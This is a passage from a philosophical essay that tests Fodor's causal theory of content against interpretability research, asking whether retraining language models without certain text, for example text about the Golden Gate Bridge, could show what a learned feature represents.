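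Retraining also can't reveal a change in the rules that doesn't change the strings. If the original machine's counter were reversed, so that the machine printed u when the counter went down and d when it went up, but the machine chose letters with the same probabilities, it would print the same strings. A network trained on them from the same starting weights would be identical, but ONE would now be active when the counter was at −1. Othello has a similar symmetry, since exchanging the two colours throughout a game leaves the list of moves unchanged. A network trained only on moves therefore can't learn that the first player's discs are black, although it can learn which discs belong to the player about to move.

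## A language model retrained without part of its text

Chawla and colleagues could change the rules of Othello because a program generated their games. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and nobody can change the world and have people write that text again. But researchers can delete part of the text and train a new model on the rest. That would test the assumption that BRIDGE, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, would not have formed if nobody had written about the bridge.

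Before asking what such an experiment says about distal content, we need to separate three questions:

1. What would the finished model do with a different input?
2. What would the model have been like with different training text?
3. What would it have been like if the world had been different, so that people had written different text?

Someone can answer the first question by typing "Bay Bridge" instead of "Golden Gate Bridge" and checking whether BRIDGE activates. They can answer the second by deleting every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge from the training text and training the model again. The third question is about, for example, a San Francisco where the bridge was never built.

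Only the third question varies the distal cause. The feature formed through this chain:

bridge → writers → training text → weights

Deleting text breaks the causal chain between the writers and the model. The bridge still stands and people still write about it, but the model isn't trained on what they wrote. If San Francisco had never had the bridge, they would have written something else, perhaps about ferries or a tunnel, and the model would have learned from that.

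### A phrase the model had never read

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, answered a question of the second kind for an unusual English construction. People normally write "five beautiful days" but sometimes write "a beautiful five days", with "a" before a plural noun and the adjective before the number. Misra and Mahowald wanted to know whether a model accepts such phrases only because it has read others like them.

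They used a collection of about 100 million words, in which a search program found 2,448 examples of the construction, or about 0.02% of the utterances. When they deleted text, they repeated other parts of the collection, so that every model still read the same number of text tokens. They trained three models on each version of the text, using a different random seed each time, and averaged the results. (The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.)

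The test had 2,027 sentences containing the construction, none of them from the training text. Each sentence came with four faulty versions, for example one without "a" and one with the adjective and number swapped. A phrase of n text tokens received this score:

score = (1/n) × log(probability according to the model ÷ probability from word frequencies alone)

The division prevents a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. A model got an item right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones.

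| Training text | Items right |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 70% |
| Construction deleted | 47% |
| Construction replaced with a scrambled order ("five beautiful a days") | about 43% |

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as separate coin tosses. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, but 47% is still well above that.

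The search program might have missed some examples, although in a final check it had found 17 of 18. Misra and Mahowald therefore replaced 300 of the examples with scrambled phrases, to see whether so few could teach a model the scrambled order. The scores hardly changed.

The models had apparently learned the construction from related phrases, such as "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time", which also treat a plural as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald deleted these too, the models assigned the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Deleting a much larger amount of unrelated text had far less effect.

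So a model can respond to a kind of phrase without having read that kind of phrase. A name is harder to infer, since sentences about other bridges would not reveal what people call this one. But plenty of text would still imply that a road crosses the water north of San Francisco, and a retrained model might form a feature for that road.

### Finding the text that mattered

In the same year, Patil and colleagues (2024) deleted the direct examples of fifteen grammatical patterns, one pattern at a time, and found that models could still learn them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the other sentences that had taught the models these patterns. One pattern requires a model to prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". The helpful sentences included one about television personalities who "also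 portray themselves", in which nothing confusing comes between the subject and the verb.

Dai and colleagues estimated how much each training sentence supported a pattern. They set aside the direct examples and retrained the model without the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the text. Each retraining used the same starting weights as the original and kept the rest of the text in the same order. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra drop appeared for all fifteen patterns and all five sets of starting weights.

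For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, deleting 60,000 of them did less damage than deleting the indirect examples. This is a problem for identifying a feature's content by the training text it depends on most, because that text could easily be about something else.

### Text from before the bridge

Another way to keep a model from learning about the Golden Gate Bridge is to train it only on text from before the bridge existed. Construction began in 1933, and the bridge opened in 1937. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of text, all meant to date from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

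The bridge may well appear in talkie's text anyway, because people in San Francisco had argued for years about the plan to build it. If so, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could have formed before the bridge existed to cause it.

These models come closer to the third question than deletion does, since real differences in the world produced the differences in the text. But the world of 1930 also lacked television and the web, and its text reaches the model through scans, so nobody could trace a difference between such a model and a modern one to a single missing bridge. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design, trained on web text, and talkie did worse on average. They suspect that scanning errors partly explain this. In separate tests, models trained on conventionally scanned old text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions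 of the same text with the same amount of computation.

Later facts also get into the training text. talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues tested their own model with questions about events up to 2025. One version gave a correct account, with the right year, of only 0.1% of the events after 1913. But it did so for only 6.2% of the earlier events, and a model with such poor recall could have been trained on a good deal more than it can reproduce. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series for which the library records gave only the year the series began.

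Removing knowledge from a finished model would be cheaper than training a model on old text. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) discusses removal for experiments on how literature might have developed differently. The model in such an experiment needs to write as if it had never had the knowledge, so suppressing references to it is not enough.

### Predicting a retrained model

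Because retraining is expensive, researchers have developed ways of estimating its results. One is the influence function. Give every training example a weight of 1, and pick an output of the trained model, such as the strength of BRIDGE on a certain sentence. The influence function is the rate at which that output would change if the weight of an example changed slightly. Deleting an example takes its weight from 1 to 0, so for a group of examples:

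predicted output = actual output − sum of the rates for the deleted examples

If BRIDGE has a strength of 8 on the sentence, and three documents have rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted strength without those documents is 7.1. The method extends a straight line from the actual model, so it should work best for small changes.

A formula gives the rates for simple statistical models, but researchers have mostly had to approximate them for neural networks. Dai and colleagues warn that the resulting scores don't directly predict what retraining would do, so they used the scores only to choose sentences and then retrained to test the choice. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also used retraining to check three such approximations. The examples these methods picked were relevant on average, but some lacked the property the researchers were looking for.

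Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the rates exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They deleted random samples of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the results with their predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a language model with about 2 billion weights, although they varied only a late stage of its training. The predictions were worse when they deleted 20%, because a linear approximation to a curve becomes less accurate as the change gets larger.

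*Datamodels* (2022) describes a method in which researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a formula that adds a fixed amount to the output for each example included. For an image classifier, the formulas predicted the outputs for new subsets almost perfectly. The tests compared each prediction with the average output of 100 models trained on the same subset, so the method predicts this average rather than the output of one particular model.

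These successes involve random deletions, but BRIDGE needs a deletion that targets one subject. Deleting a random 1% of the text removes only about 1% of the mentions of the bridge. Deleting every mention might remove less text overall, but it would be a much bigger change for BRIDGE.

Adding up separate effects can also give a badly wrong total. Suppose either of two encyclopedia articles is enough for the feature to form. Deleting just one makes no difference, so both rates may be close to zero, and their sum then wrongly implies that deleting both would make no difference. The same problem arises when cows can reach COW by sight or by sound, because cutting either route alone changes nothing.

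### The cost of trying every combination

The sure way to find such cases is to retrain on every combination of documents. Sorting the training text into just ten groups, each either included or left out, gives 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the text (one of them empty). Training on each version with five random seeds takes 5,120 runs.

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models, each with only 67 million weights, in about 5,700 hours of processor time, or 21 hours per model. At that rate, 5,120 runs would take about 108,000 hours, or more than 12 years on one processor. An eleventh group would double the number of runs. Leaving out one group at a time takes only 55 runs, including five on the complete text, but it would miss the two encyclopedia articles if they were in different groups.

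*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports training runs that were identical down to the last bit until one row of one batch of text differed. Everything afterwards was deterministic, so any later difference between the runs came from that row. The two texts in the experiment differed both in whether they were true, which depends on the world, and in whether they were attested, which depends on what people have written. The design could not separate these, so even a perfectly measured difference can leave open whether the world or the text explains it.

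### What should the model read instead?

Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would have to decide what, if anything, to put in place of the deleted text. Misra and Mahowald repeated other sentences. Dai and colleagues put in nothing and compared the result with that of randomly deleting the same amount of text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed training documents that might contain dangerous biological knowledge. In the last stage of training one model, they replaced these with documents that a keyword search had flagged but a second check had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. They trained the filtered models on slightly more than one full pass through their text, to match the 550 billion tokens used to train the unfiltered model.

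The result also depends on whether whole documents or individual text tokens are deleted. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried both with medical material in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Removing text tokens reduced medical ability just as much and did less harm to other abilities. For the bridge, deleting whole documents would also remove much about San Francisco, while deleting only the name would leave stories about driving across the strait.

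Researchers can leave a sentence out of the training text in two ways. They can delete it from the file, which moves later sentences up and puts them in different batches. Or, as in the mathematics of *MAGIC*, they can keep it but give it a weight of zero, which leaves everything else in place.

Anyone who asks about the nearest world in which cows don't cause COW faces the same kind of decision. If the cows are still there, someone has to decide how they look, sound and smell, and the answer depends on that choice. Putnam thought people settle such matters by judging what is reasonable to consider. Researchers who retrain a model also make a judgement, but they have to write it into a program, which someone who disagrees can change and run again. If repeated sentences, substitute documents and an empty gap all give the same result, it no longer matters which is nearest to the original, but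 if the results differ, the experiments don't show which one to believe.

### The same text and another seed

Two models can differ even if they are trained on the same text. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, with five random seeds for each size. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. The larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started.

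The disagreement was greatest for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, the trained models agreed less than untrained ones did. This is a problem for an experiment on the name of a bridge, because if BRIDGE failed to form in a retrained model, the cause might be the seed rather than the missing text. The models may be more alike on a larger scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models with different seeds had strikingly similar overall structure.

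Researchers can average over many random seeds, which shows what this kind of training tends to produce, or keep the original seed and ask what would have happened to this particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom argue for keeping the seed when the question is about an individual model. With the seed and the order of the data fixed, training on a given set of examples has only one possible result.

Keeping the seed fits Fodor's reply to Block that one connection should break while all else stays equal. But Fodor's condition is about laws, and a result that appears with one seed and vanishes with the next doesn't look much like a law. A supporter would probably want to use the same seed within each comparison and get the same outcome for most seeds. Dai and colleagues met that standard by pairing every retrained model with its original and finding the effect with all five sets of starting weights.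 Their task was easier than studying BRIDGE would be, because they measured which sentences a model prefers, and the same sentences can be used to test every model.

### Is it still the same feature?

Researchers can say that BRIDGE would have lost a cause only if they can find BRIDGE in the retrained model. They have trouble finding the same feature twice even when the language model doesn't change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed of the sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks a model's activity into features. Just 30% of the features from a large autoencoder appeared with both seeds.

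Smaller autoencoders do better. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) pairs the features from two runs one to one and counts a pair as the same if the similarity of their directions is above 0.7. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives figures for three larger sizes. The models and matching methods differed, so the table shows only a rough trend.

| Source | Features in the autoencoder | Share found again with another seed |
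|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% on average |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 | 30% |

BRIDGE came from an autoencoder with 34 million features. It may still be a stable feature, because frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A feature can also disappear while the structure behind it remains. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that unstable features often lie in a small region of the model's activity that does reappear. Each autoencoder divides that region differently, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the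 same sheet of paper.

The 0.7 test also can't be applied directly unless training keeps the retrained language model close to the original. Otherwise, a direction in one model has no fixed counterpart in the other. Even within one Othello network, Chawla and colleagues needed a rotation to match up the two kinds of board.

Researchers could instead identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, and say that BRIDGE in the new model is whatever feature responds to "Golden Gate Bridge". But then they can't discover that BRIDGE has stopped responding to those words, because a feature that didn't respond to them wouldn't count as BRIDGE. If the new model had a feature for ferries across the Golden Gate, researchers couldn't tell from this test whether BRIDGE's causes had changed or a different feature had replaced it.

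They could also look at what the feature does, for example whether amplifying it makes the model write about the bridge. That at least leaves open which inputs activate it. This helps Fodor less, because he wanted the causes of a symbol to fix its meaning without relying on its effects. He also can't identify the feature as the one that means the bridge, because meaning is what he set out to explain.

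This problem doesn't arise in Fodor's examples. A word keeps its spelling when its causes change, and a farmer's neurons stay where they are if the cows start to look different. Misra and Mahowald could also rely on spelling, because they scored phrases. But a feature in a retrained model has no spelling, and the original model's starting weights contain no BRIDGE to track through the new training.

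### Which answers can Fodor use?

Questions about what a finished model would do with a different input have exact answers. These answers describe the model at a single time, as Fodor's synchronic clause requires, so he can use these counterfactuals. But they favour the text over the bridge as the content, because the bridge affects a finished model only through its inputs.

Researchers have measured how removing training text changes small models, and they have reasonably good estimates for some larger ones, at least when the deletion is small and random. For a feature, the result also depends on how researchers match it to a feature in the new model. But these results concern how the weights came about, and the synchronic clause excludes that kind of dependence. Knowing what another course of training would have produced therefore doesn't show that any present connection in the original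 model depends on another.

Dropping the clause for artificial networks, on the grounds that their history is much easier to study than a farmer's, would not help show that BRIDGE is about the bridge. If BRIDGE failed to form when the network was retrained without certain documents, that would show a dependence on documents.

An experiment that favoured the bridge over the text as the content would have to vary the bridge itself and let people write accordingly. Researchers can do the equivalent when a program produces the training data, as they did with the rules of Othello, though the dependence they find is still diachronic. Nobody has measured this for ordinary text. A language model could generate articles about a San Francisco without its bridge, and a second model could be trained on them, but the result would depend on the first model's prediction of what people would have written.
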